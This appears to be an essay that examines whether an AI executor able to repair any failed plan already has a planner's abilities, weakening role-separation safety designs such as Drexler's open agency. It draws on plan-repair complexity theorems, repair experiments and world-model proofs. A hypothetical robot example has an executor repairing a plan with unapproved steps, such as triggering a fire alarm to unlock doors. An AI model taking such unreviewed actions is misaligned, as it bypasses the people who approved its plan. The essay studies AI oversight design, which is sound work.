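# Whether an AI executor that can repair plans is itself a planner

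## Plans, executors and repairs

In role separation, one AI system writes a plan, another evaluates it and a third, the executor, carries it out, each with its own permissions. Its supporters in AI safety hope to avoid a single system that both devises a plan and acts on it unchecked. But plans often fail partway, and designers often let the executor change them when that happens. One argument against role separation is that an executor able to repair any broken plan must already have a planner's abilities, so separating the two adds little safety.

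The terms of this dispute come from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how a program can compute a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planner takes a starting state and a goal and produces such a sequence. An executor carries out an approved plan and observes what happens after each step. This split dates back to the field's best-known planner, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described in *STRIPS* and which was developed at the Stanford Research Institute. In the same year, Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a separate program that carried out those plans on the institute's robot. PLANEX1 ran only the part of a plan that the task still needed, and it could run parts of the plan again.

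### States, actions and goals

STRIPS left its name to a notation that planning researchers still use. In the version that Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, set out, a state is a set of conditions. The conditions in the set are true and all others are false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before an executor can carry it out, and effects, which come as two lists: the add list holds the conditions that become true, and the delete list holds those that stop being true. A goal is a set of conditions that must hold at the end. The result of an action *a* in a state *S* is then

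Result(*S*, *a*) = (*S* ∪ add(*a*)) − delete(*a*), if *S* contains every precondition of *a*; otherwise the result is undefined.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. To check it, one applies the first action to the initial state, the second action to the resulting state, and so on. The plan solves the problem if the last state contains every goal condition. If an action's preconditions do not hold when it is applied, every later state is undefined. Nebel and Koehler also allow preconditions and goals that require a condition to be false, but the example below does not need them. The notation cannot express probability or partial knowledge. They use it for theoretical work, knowing that working planners have richer languages.

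Suppose a robot in a research building has to put a vial in the fridge of a locked lab. It has an approved four-step plan.

| Step | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the vial | robot at bench; vial on bench | robot holds vial | vial on bench |
| 2. Take corridor A | robot at bench | robot at lab door | robot at bench |
| 3. Open the lab door with the badge | robot at lab door; robot has badge; reader works | open door ahead | (none) |
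| 4. Put the vial in the fridge | robot holds vial; open door ahead | vial in fridge | robot holds vial |

The initial state is {robot at bench, vial on bench, robot has badge, reader works}, and the goal is {vial in fridge}. After two steps, the state should be {robot at lab door, robot holds vial, robot has badge, reader works}. The third step adds "open door ahead". The fourth and last step, which covers the walk to the fridge and back to the door, adds "vial in fridge", so the plan solves the problem.

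### When a plan fails

The robot presents its badge at the lab door and nothing happens, because the badge reader is broken. The third step has the precondition "reader works", which is false in the real state, so the results of the third and fourth steps are undefined.

A plan failure is a point in execution where the executor can no longer carry out the rest of the plan, or where doing so would no longer reach the goal. The dead reader causes the first kind of failure. *Plan stability*, a much-cited comparison by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues of ways to replace a broken plan, also includes changes of goal among the reasons for replacing one. If the lab's manager decides midway that the vial belongs in the freezer, the plan has failed even though the executor can still carry out every remaining step.

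*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anomalies from plan failures. A state is anomalous if it differs from the predicted one, but an anomaly breaks the plan only if some later step loses a precondition. If someone had propped the lab door open, the robot would have met an anomalous state, but its plan would still have worked. An executor built like PLANEX1 could have skipped the badge.

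A failure can also be found before the executor reaches it. If a notice about the dead reader arrives while the robot is still at the bench, the next two steps remain possible, so the failure can be found only by simulating the remaining steps in order from the current state. Zaidins and colleagues call this a predicted failure. Finding it early lets the robot choose another corridor from the bench instead of having to walk back from the door.

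### What the robot could do about the door

To repair a plan is to change the rest of it after a failure so that it again reaches the goal. The robot with the vial has several possible repairs, and they differ in how much freedom they give it. From least to most:

1. Retry. The robot presents the badge again. This helps with a passing fault and does nothing for a reader that stays dead.
2. Take a second route that the approved plan already lists. Corridor B leads to a back door with a keypad, and the plan includes an instruction to go round that way if the front door will not open. The executor decides when to switch; the planner has already decided where to.
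3. Call a technician. The call is useful for almost any fault in the building and requires no knowledge of how the lab is laid out. The robot waits, with the vial warming in its gripper, until a person restores the missing condition.
4. Invent any route to the goal. The robot may combine all the actions it can perform, in any order. It might follow a colleague through the door, or set off the fire alarm, which in this building releases the locks.

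A designer can rule out the fourth option by giving the executor a repair vocabulary, a fixed set of actions it may use in repairs. Designers face pressure to allow more freedom because many different things can go wrong. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, write that a system can deal with uncertainty either by anticipating every contingency while planning or by responding when something disruptive happens. They consider some means of producing new courses of action necessary when there is no model of the uncertainty or no bound on the number of unexpected situations.

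In STRIPS notation, setting off the fire alarm is as good a repair as going round to the keypad, because both end in a state that contains "vial in fridge". If the people in the building object to one of them, someone has to write that objection into the goal, the preconditions or the list of permitted actions.

### Repairing, planning again and sending the problem back

Researchers often use "repair" more narrowly, for changes that keep as much of the old plan as possible, and contrast it with planning again from the current state. Saetti and Scala make the contrast exact. Their repair problem consists of a planning problem and an old plan, and a new plan solves it whenever it solves the planning problem. What changes is which solution counts as best. The best repair is the one at the smallest distance from the old plan, where the distance between plans π and π′ is

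*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

the number of actions dropped plus the number of actions added. Repeated actions count each time, and the order of actions does not matter.

At the lab door, two approved steps remain: open the door with the badge and put the vial in the fridge. Going round by corridor B drops one action (the badge) and adds two (the corridor and the keypad), for a distance of 3. Setting off the fire alarm drops one action and adds one, for a distance of 2, so it counts as the smaller change. The distance counts the actions that differ between the plans and doesn't measure whether the person who approved the old plan would accept the new one.

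There is still good reason to keep changes small when people have to check them. Saetti and Scala point to plans that humans have already validated with considerable effort. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues use the term "reverification complexity" for the effort of comparing an old plan with its replacement. Their example is a planetary rover, whose changed plans must satisfy mission controllers on Earth as well as mechanical and electrical checks on board.

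Planning again from the current state means treating the state at the moment of failure as a new initial state and ignoring the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues note that rovers often do this for path planning, because when a rock blocks the way, finding a new path can be quicker than repairing the old one. However, the new plan may differ from the old one for no good reason. Saetti and Scala measured this difference on problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition. They disturbed each initial state by executing one, two or five random actions, then ran planners both from scratch and with a method that penalizes every departure from the old plan. On the Caldera problems, a leading planner, Delfi1, could keep exactly the old actions when the method penalized changes, but its plans from scratch differed from the old ones by an average distance of about four. On the Nurikabe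 problems, the average distance was 3.7 with the penalty and 14.9 without it.

An old plan can also matter because other agents rely on it. Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that depends on a second rover to relay its scientific results to Earth. If the second rover replans only for its own goals, it may achieve all of them but leave the first without a relay. The researchers therefore treat such commitments as constraints on the new plan, separate from any preference for keeping it similar to the old one.

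Whether a repair exists can depend on how repair is defined. Zaidins and colleagues compared three repair algorithms for hierarchical planners, which break a large task into smaller ones by following written methods. Suppose a robot can get into the lab by two methods, corridor A with the badge or corridor B with the keypad, and the badge fails after the robot has taken corridor A. Two of the algorithms, SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER, can restart the task with the other method, so the robot's full record is corridor A, corridor B, keypad. The third, REWRITE, accepts only a plan that the methods could have produced from the beginning, including the steps already taken. No method produces that sequence, so the failure has no repair under REWRITE's definition.

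A smaller difference between SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER concerns rules written as conditions on methods. For example, a method may use corridor A only when there are no visitors in it, even though the walk is possible either way. SHOPFIXER requires such conditions to hold for methods that have not yet begun. When IPYHOPPER tests the remaining plan, it requires only that the actions be possible.

An executor can also leave the new planning to the planner. Talamadupula and colleagues describe how PLANEX did this when rerunning a step was not an option. It sent the change in state back to STRIPS, which returned actions leading to a state from which the original plan could resume. For the vial, the planner would receive {robot at lab door, robot holds vial, robot has badge} and might return the actions of taking corridor B and using the keypad, after which the robot would resume the old plan at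 step four. The executor detects the failure, reports the state and waits, and the planner's answer can go through the same approval as the first plan. The wait can be long for a rover on another planet, which has few chances to communicate and a long signal delay. Talamadupula and colleagues give this as one of the reasons for automating a rover's planning.

### Role separation in Drexler's open agency

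Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* sets out a well-known version of role separation. It contrasts an open agency with a unitary agent, a single system that forms plans internally, where they may be unreadable, and then acts on them. An open agency divides this work among different components. Generative models, such as large language models, receive a goal as a prompt and produce a variety of plans, most of which will go unused. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one. Task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within schedules and budgets. Independent monitoring guides changes to the plans as results come in.

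Drexler has in mind large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, and he accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task like playing a board game. In his scheme, the components have different roles but need not differ in ability. The plan has to pass between them in a form that the next component can interpret and that people, with some caveats, may be able to read. He restated the scheme in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where humans with AI advisers choose among the plans and specialised systems execute bounded tasks with defined authority and resources. He writes there that problems of correction do not arise "when plans include plans for revising plans". He does not specify in either essay how much of that revision an executor may do alone.

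In the research building, a generative model might draft several plans for getting the vial to the fridge. A critic might object to one that crosses the public lobby, and the lab's manager might then approve the plan that uses corridor A and the badge. But if the badge reader fails and the robot repairs the plan itself, it takes steps that neither the critic nor the manager has seen.

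## The argument that a general repairer is a planner

The case against role separation rests on one kind of executor, the general repairer, which can repair any failure for which some repair exists. Written out in full, the argument has seven steps:

1. An arbitrary failure leaves the executor in an arbitrary state, with a goal still to reach.
2. Solving every such case is the same task as planning.
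3. That task needs a world model, meaning information that lets a system predict the results of actions.
4. It also needs search, meaning the comparison of possible action sequences by their predicted results before acting.
5. So the executor has a planner's abilities.
6. Role separation was safe because the executor lacked those abilities.
7. So role separation adds little safety.

Steps 1 and 2 describe a computational task, and theorems from the 1990s and later largely settle them. Steps 3 and 4 are about how a system performs the task, and steps 6 and 7 are about the implications for safety, so these four steps need other kinds of evidence.

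### The problem a failure leaves behind

A failure leaves the executor in a state *S* that does not satisfy its goal *G*. Liberatore's *The Complexity of Modified Instances* treats this as a planning problem with a different initial state. For the robot at the dead badge reader, the problem consists of its current state, the goal {vial in fridge} and the actions it can take. Nothing in that description marks it as a repair, since a planner could receive exactly the same problem with no earlier plan.

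Some failures seem to change the available actions but not the state, as when a gripper breaks or a software tool goes offline. In *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, Liberatore proves that an action can be given a new precondition, true exactly when the action is available, and that the altered problem has a plan if and only if the original does. Losing an action can then be treated as a difference between the actual state and the predicted one. In the vial plan, "reader works" is already a precondition of this kind.

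The weak point of step 1 is the word "arbitrary". Most failures change very little. For example, one reader may stop working while the rest of the building stays as it was. An executor that meets only small disturbances never faces an arbitrary state. Step 1 holds for a general repairer because, by definition, it must handle every failure, however unlikely. If small disturbances were always easy to repair, the argument would apply only to an executor that nobody needs to build. This is why it matters that several of the proofs below concern changes to a single condition.

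### How hard planning is

Nebel and Koehler compare planning with repair by worst-case complexity, which is how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest problems of each size grows with problem size. They use a yes-or-no version of planning called PLANSAT, in which the task is to decide whether a problem has a plan. Producing a plan is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a system that always finds a plan when there is one can also answer the yes-or-no question.

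A problem with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ possible states. The vial problem has eight conditions, so it has 256 states, few enough to list by hand. A building with 60 conditions has more than a quintillion. The shortest plan may pass through a large share of those states, in which case even writing it down would take too long.

Memory is less of a difficulty. A machine that always guesses the right next action needs to store only the current state and a count of the steps so far. It can stop after 2ⁿ steps, because a longer plan would visit some state twice, so the count takes about *n* binary digits. A classic theorem converts any such machine into an ordinary one that uses only moderately more memory.

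PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input (as *n*² or *n*³ does), however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including everything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Nobody knows such a method, and most researchers expect that none exists, though this has not been proved. Tom Bylander showed in the early 1990s that PLANSAT is PSPACE-complete.

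### Planning as a special case of repair

In Nebel and Koehler's definition of the repair problem, which they call MODSAT, the input is a new planning problem, an old plan that solved a problem with the same conditions and actions, and a number *k*. The question is whether the new problem has a plan that keeps at least *k* steps of the old one.

Their Proposition 1 is that repair is at least as hard as planning, and its proof is one sentence long. If the old plan is empty and *k* is 0, there is nothing to keep, so the question becomes whether the new problem has a plan. Every planning problem is therefore a repair problem with an empty old plan.

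The old plan can be empty in practice. Suppose the vial is already in the fridge, so the approved plan for getting it there has no steps. A visitor then takes the vial out and leaves it on the bench, where the robot is standing. If the robot is allowed to repair this failure, it has to produce all four steps of the new plan itself.

Proposition 2 is that MODSAT is also PSPACE-complete, so in general repair is no harder than planning either. The guessing machine described above needs only a small extension. It first guesses which steps of the old plan to keep, then guesses the new plan one step at a time. *Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) presents working software that turns repair into planning. The program rewrites a repair problem as a slightly larger ordinary planning problem, in which the cost of a plan is its distance from the old one. Any off-the-shelf planner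 that can minimise cost will then find the plan closest to the old one.

Proposition 1 also holds when the form of actions is restricted. For instance, if each action may change only one condition, planning is still a special case of repair under the same restriction. This matters because no real executor can handle every problem. An executor that can repair any failure in one narrow class of problems, starting from any old plan, including the empty one, can also do all the planning in that class.

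### Building a plan from small repairs

The empty-plan case can seem unfair, because people who propose an executor that can repair plans have in mind a nearly correct plan and a small change. Nebel and Koehler anticipate this objection and consider a much weaker repairer. The only change it must handle is one additional goal condition. Given a working plan and that condition, it returns a plan that achieves both the old goal and the new condition.

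Let the goal consist of the conditions *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ. Start with the empty plan π₀, which solves the problem of achieving nothing, and call the repairer once for each condition:

πᵢ = Repair(πᵢ₋₁, {*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ}), for *i* = 1, …, *m*.

The last plan, πₘ, achieves the whole goal after *m* calls, one for each goal condition. If the repairer finds no plan at call *i*, the full problem has none, because any plan that achieves all *m* conditions also achieves the first *i*.

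The vial problem has only one goal condition, so a single call would return the whole four-step plan. To illustrate multiple calls, suppose the robot must also sign a log that hangs just inside the lab door and then return to the bench. Signing requires "robot at lab door" and "open door ahead", and adds "log signed". Walking back requires "robot at lab door", adds "robot at bench", and deletes "robot at lab door" and "open door ahead".

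| Call | Goal | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vial in fridge | pick up the vial; take corridor A; open the door with the badge; put the vial in the fridge |
| 2 | vial in fridge; log signed | the plan from call 1, then sign the log |
| 3 | vial in fridge; log signed; robot at bench | the plan from call 2, then walk back to the bench |

The robot now has a six-step plan that no planner wrote. Each call changed the goal by one condition, yet call 1 produced four of the six steps. The order of the conditions can also affect how much work a call takes. If "robot at bench" had come first, the repairer would have returned the empty plan, since the robot starts at the bench. Adding "vial in fridge" would then have taken five new steps, because the robot also has to return to the bench.

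This construction proves Theorem 6. If each of these small repairs were quick, *m* of them in a row would be quick too, and so would planning. So wherever planning is PSPACE-hard or NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE or in NP), repairing a plan to meet one new goal condition is too. Nebel and Koehler measure effort against the size of the planning problem and ignore the length of the old plan. If they counted it, an exponentially long old plan could make a very slow repair look fast relative to its input.

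Theorem 6 concerns a repairer that keeps as much of the old plan as possible. Theorem 8 extends the result to repairers that may change any part of the plan, since the construction doesn't depend on how much the repairer keeps. Theorem 8 supports step 2 better, because an executor in trouble at a lab door may have no reason to preserve old steps. It also shows how a loop of a few lines turns such a repairer into a planner without changing its internals, as long as whoever runs the loop can give it one goal after another.

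### An old plan as a hint

Execution failures change the state more often than the goal. Nebel and Koehler remark that their theorems also apply when the initial states differ by one condition, and Liberatore proves a result of this kind directly. MODSAT requires the new plan to keep part of the old one, whereas Liberatore treats the old plan as a hint that the repairer may use or ignore. Such a hint can't make the problem harder, and one would hope that it makes it easier.

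His proof, applied to the vial example, starts with any planning problem and adds one condition, "courier on duty", and one action, "hand the job to the courier". The action requires the courier to be on duty and achieves the whole goal, so a one-step plan works while he is there. If he goes home and no action can bring him back, that plan is useless and the robot must solve the original problem. Since the original could be any planning problem, determining whether a repair exists is PSPACE-complete even when only one condition of the initial state has changed.

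Liberatore's second theorem rules out the possible defense that the planner chose a bad plan and that a more instructive one would have helped with the repair. He changes every action except calling on the courier so that it requires the courier to be off duty. While the courier is on duty, calling on him is then the only plan, so the planner could not have chosen a more instructive one.

Liberatore finds these results unsurprising, since people had already noticed that one changed condition can make a whole plan worthless. The results do show that small disturbances are not always easy to repair. But they apply to a repairer that has only the old plan. A repairer that also has data computed in advance for this purpose can handle small changes with little computation.

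### Keeping the approved plan can make repair harder

Ordering the executor to keep as many approved steps as possible can make its task harder than planning from scratch. A designer might give this order to make the executor's job more modest, and people who have to check the changes would welcome it. But in Theorem 4, Nebel and Koehler identify a class of problems in which planning takes polynomial time while repair under this order is NP-complete.

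Their proof relies on satisfiability, the standard NP-complete puzzle. It gives a number of variables, each of which must be either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause at once. Nebel and Koehler translate this puzzle into a repair problem in the following way:

- At the start, each variable has two markers, "may be true" and "may be false", and both are present.
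- The old plan removes all the markers one at a time and then switches on an evaluation stage. With *m* variables, that makes 2*m* removals followed by *m* + 1 switching steps.
- The new goal requires a value for every variable and a tick against every clause. The actions that supply these work only after all the switching steps, and they need a marker that is still present.

Planning from scratch is easy here. The planner leaves every marker in place and switches on the evaluation stage. Each clause can then use whichever marker suits it, even if one clause treats *x* as true and another treats it as false. The repairer, however, may drop only *m* steps of the old plan, and it must drop one removal for each variable to leave that variable a marker. Each variable therefore ends up with exactly one marker, and so one value, and choosing which removals to drop amounts to solving the satisfiability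 puzzle. Theorem 5 gives the same result for problems whose old and new goals differ by one condition.

Repair can be harder than planning only in classes of problems where planning is easy. If planning in a class is already NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, then by Theorem 3 repair in that class has the same complexity. Theorem 4 applies only when the surviving steps must stay in their old order. When order does not matter, as in the distance measure that Saetti and Scala use, Nebel and Koehler could not find a class in which repair is harder than planning.

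It follows that finding the largest reusable part of an old plan is itself PSPACE-hard. When Nebel and Koehler write that "plan generation and plan modification cannot be separated", they mean that a repair program has no computationally easy way to decide which steps to keep before it starts planning the rest. Their claim does not address whether two systems can usefully hold two roles.

### Repair is often quicker in practice

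Saetti and Scala write that practitioners widely regard repair as more effective than planning from scratch in many cases, and they cite Nebel and Koehler in the same passage. Nebel and Koehler thought it plausible that reusing a plan would often save time, and they ran experiments with two programs to find out when it did.

The first program, SPA, had to plan how to build a tower of eight blocks, starting from a stored plan for a tower of another size. When all the blocks began on the table in both the old and the new problem, reuse never took more effort in total than planning from scratch. When some of the blocks began in stacks, the savings became unpredictable, and adapting the old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as making a new one. Nebel and Koehler ran SPA without its special guidance for block problems and note that it performs much better with that guidance.

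The other program, MRL, saved time by reusing plans when the task was to read, save and delete messages in a Unix mail system, but with blocks, reuse was always slower than planning from scratch. The difference came from matching, or deciding which object in the new problem corresponds to which object in the stored plan. There are a great many ways to match identical blocks, but fewer ways to match messages and mailboxes, because a message can't correspond to a mailbox. An executor halfway through its own plan has no matching to do, because the plan already refers to a particular vial and door. MRL's poor results with blocks are therefore weak evidence about repair during execution. SPA's slow adaptations are more relevant because the adaptation itself took the time.

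Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, cite three studies in which a method that replays the reasoning behind an old plan solved problems faster than the planner it was built on. They present this as an apparent conflict with Nebel and Koehler, and they credit Au and colleagues with resolving it in 2002. According to that resolution, the result that repair is harder than planning applies only to repairers that must keep as much of the old plan as possible, which the replay method need not do. This is correct for Theorem 4. But Theorem 8, the result that matters for step 2, covers repairers that need not keep any of the old plan, so it still applies to the replay method.

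More recent experiments had mixed results. In tests on randomly disturbed competition problems, Saetti and Scala also counted how many problems each planner solved within half an hour when it replanned from scratch and when it looked for a plan close to the old one. A* and Delfi1 had to find the best possible plan, while Lama and BFWS could stop at the first one they found.

| Planner | Solved by planning again | Solved by repair |
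|---|---|---|
| A* | 181 | 193 |
| Delfi1 | 243 | 222 |
| Lama | 247 | 250 |
| BFWS | 173 | 186 |

Repair did better than planning again with three of the four planners. The overall margins were small, but the results differed widely between kinds of problem. With Lama, repair solved 51 of the Data-Net problems against 15 for planning again, but only 14 of the Agricola problems against 37. The size of the disturbance mattered for the planners that had to find the best plan. With A*, repair led by 75 to 60 after one random action but trailed by 53 to 59 after five. Saetti and Scala suspect that the old actions become less relevant as the state drifts, so trying to reuse them misdirects the search. They found no such decline with Lama and BFWS.

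All four programs are planners, and each did both jobs. The table therefore compares each planner's performance on two kinds of problem, and gives no reason to think that a simpler machine could do the repairs.

An executor that tries to repair first and plans again only when that fails may also pay twice. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (2012) warns that futile attempts at repair can make the whole process costlier than planning again at once. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, builds a mathematical model of this choice in which it is best to repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage. He measures depth by the share of the plan that depends on the broken steps. If one step breaks at random in a plan of *n* steps, the expected number of steps that need checking is

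1 + *R*/*n*,

where *R* is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The vial plan has four such pairs (the fridge step depends on all three others, and the badge step depends on the corridor), so on average a single broken step puts two of its four steps in doubt. In a plan whose steps were all independent, the number would be one. Tewari tested the model numerically and did not run it on real agents, but it gives a plausible reason for the successes of repair: most failures leave much of the plan standing.

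### What quick repairs do to the argument

None of these experiments contradicts the theorems, which are worst-case results about an executor that must handle every problem. As Liberatore notes, a hardness proof shows that hard cases exist, but the remaining cases may still be easy. A robot that reroutes around a dead reader in a tenth of a second has solved one easy case. A general repairer would also have to succeed when the courier has gone home and nothing in the old plan is useful. Bylander proved that modifying a plan takes less computation on average than making a new one when the old and new problems are similar, but his proof assumes an enormous number of available actions, which Nebel and Koehler consider unrealistic.

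The same reply limits what step 2 can establish. An executor that repairs the twenty most common failures and asks for help with the rest is not a general repairer, so none of these theorems shows that it has a planner's abilities. Some sets of repair actions are also simple enough to make repair provably easy. Nebel and Koehler mention a promising case from industry, where manufacturers write the process plan for a new product by editing the plan for a similar one. The old plan is a reliable guide there because similar designs have similar plans. Much of the dispute over role separation therefore depends on how much an executor has to be able to repair, which a designer can partly control.

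For an executor that does have to repair everything, steps 1 and 2 hold, and its task is planning. But the proofs don't establish anything about a particular building. Complexity results describe how effort grows as problems get larger without limit, whereas a research lab has a fixed number of doors and a finite list of possible failures.

They also do not describe what happens inside the executor. Nebel and Koehler's construction requires only that the repairer take a plan and a goal and return another plan, so it would work whatever method the repairer used. Liberatore observes that complexity theory can classify problems but not the methods people use to solve them. Those methods can differ a great deal. REWRITE, one of the three repair algorithms that Zaidins and colleagues compared, replans from scratch, which made it slower than the other two in every domain tested.

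So the proofs equate two tasks without determining how either system works internally. A robot could get around a broken badge reader by predicting where each corridor leads and comparing the routes. It could also follow a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) that someone else worked out long before the badge reader broke.

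## Whether competent repair requires a world model

According to step 3, an executor that can repair any failure must have a world model. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, with no stored description of its surroundings. Such a robot would present its badge, sense that the door was still shut, turn round and try the next corridor.

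The strongest evidence for step 3 is a proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has a world model encoded in its behaviour, whether or not its designers gave it one. The paper defines a world model as an estimate, with a known margin of error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. This is narrower than the usage described in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), which notes that people apply the term to predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model.

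### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with some probability *P*. STRIPS problems are the special case in which every *P* is 0 or 1. Richens and colleagues also assume that these probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other.

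A simple goal specifies some states or actions and a time (now, the next step or eventually). Simple goals can form a sequence, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a set series of actions, each of which must produce the right result. If it takes ten actions, each one is a sub-goal, so the goal has depth 10. The goal "eventually, vial in fridge" has depth 1 because it has only one sub-goal, even though the robot needs four actions to achieve it.

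The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same input. For every goal of depth *n* or less, an agent with failure rate δ must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible robot would get the vial into the fridge 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

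Theorem 1 states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for *n* greater than 1.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof is a method for extracting the estimates by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. Suppose the badge reader has become erratic and opens the lab door with a fixed probability at each attempt. An examiner wants to learn this probability from the robot's behaviour. She gives it a goal with two alternatives, each of which begins with a different action:

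- turn left, then present the badge ten times, starting from a closed door each time, and have the door open at most *k* times;
- turn right, then do the same and have the door open more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence the reader, so its only decision is which way to turn, and it does best by turning towards the more likely outcome. The examiner repeats the question for each *k* from 0 to 10. When *k* is 0, turning left succeeds only if the reader fails ten times in a row. When *k* is 10, turning right can't succeed. As *k* increases, a competent robot switches from right to left somewhere in between.

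If the reader works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best possible robot therefore switches at *k* = 7, and the examiner estimates the probability as 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point. With δ = 0.4 it could wait until *k* = 8 to switch, because turning right at *k* = 7 succeeds 38% of the time, which is just over 60% of the 62% available on the left. The estimate would then be 0.8, so a higher failure rate makes the result less precise.

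Each attempt uses two sub-goals, presenting the badge and getting a particular result, and the first turn uses one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Deeper goals allow more attempts and so a finer estimate, just as more tosses give a better idea of whether a coin is fair. The examiner can fill in the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. She never looks inside the robot, and because she needs only its first turn, the robot never has to carry out the ten attempts.

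### How accurate the model has to be

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is uninformative because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The bound falls to 0.37 at depth 5 and 0.11 at depth 50. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it keeps up that performance to a depth of about 440, it has to encode the same probability to within 0.11.

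The theorem's bound is weak for rare events. For a probability of 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and depth 50, the error bound is 0.02, twice the probability, so the theorem allows a highly competent agent to treat a one-in-a-hundred fault as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited depth or some failures need to learn only the more common transitions. This limitation matters for an executor because many plan failures are rare events.

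But when *P* is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 never picks an alternative that cannot succeed when the other one can, so a single either-or goal with one attempt is enough to determine *P*. So in the deterministic worlds of classical planning, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions encodes exactly what every action does.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. To extract the models, they used a simpler set of goals with a weaker guarantee. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of the lengths and depths they tried.

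| Steps of training | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Mean error, goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

At every training length and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Recovery still worked. The mean error fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as in the theorem, as training let the agents handle deeper goals with a low average failure rate. This makes step 3 more plausible for real executors, which will be good at most tasks but fail completely at a few.

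Richens and colleagues describe the errors as averages over all combinations of state, action and next state. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so an estimate of zero for all of them would have a mean error of 0.05. Only agents trained for about 4,000 steps or more did better than that. An all-zero estimate would be useless for prediction, so the steady improvement with training is better evidence than the size of the errors.

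The agents were also model-based, in that each one learned transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with them. The experiment is a fair test of the extraction method, which used only the agents' choices. But these agents were designed to learn world models, so the experiment does not test whether agents built without one acquire one. The argument that they do depends on the theorem.

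### Randomised agents and hidden states

The theorem assumes that an agent chooses deterministically and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves versions of the theorem without either assumption, so they can also apply to executors that choose at random or see only part of the state.

Cifuentes's proof requires a randomising agent to have a failure rate below 1/2. If the rate could be 1/2 or more, the agent could toss a coin between left and right at every question and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, so the examiner would learn nothing from its choices. Below 1/2, she can compare how often the agent turns each way, but she gets a less precise answer. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 49, the bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that does not randomise.

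His result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that a robot could never tell a corridor from a cupboard. It holds because the either-or goals need no skilful movement. A robot that wanders at random will eventually come to the door and present its badge the required number of times, and the only decision that requires knowledge is the first turn. Cifuentes notes that there must be no penalty for slowness and that the goals must refer to the real state of the world, which means the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. An executor whose job is to make the fridge's sensor register a vial can succeed with less knowledge of the building than one whose job is to get the vial into the fridge.

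Cifuentes also shows that competence at a fairly simple family of goals is enough to imply a world model. The original proof uses goals that join a very large number of sequences with "or", one for each possible order of successes and failures. His goals join only two sequences, such as "turn left and have the door open three times in a row, or turn right and have it fail to open once". If the reader works 70% of the time, three openings in a row have a probability of 34% and one failure has 30%, so the best possible robot turns left. If the examiner asks for four openings in a row, their probability drops to 24% and the robot turns right. From these two choices alone, the examiner can work out that the reader's probability of working is between 0.68 and 0.72. As depth increases, the guaranteed error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

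### A new goal or a changed world

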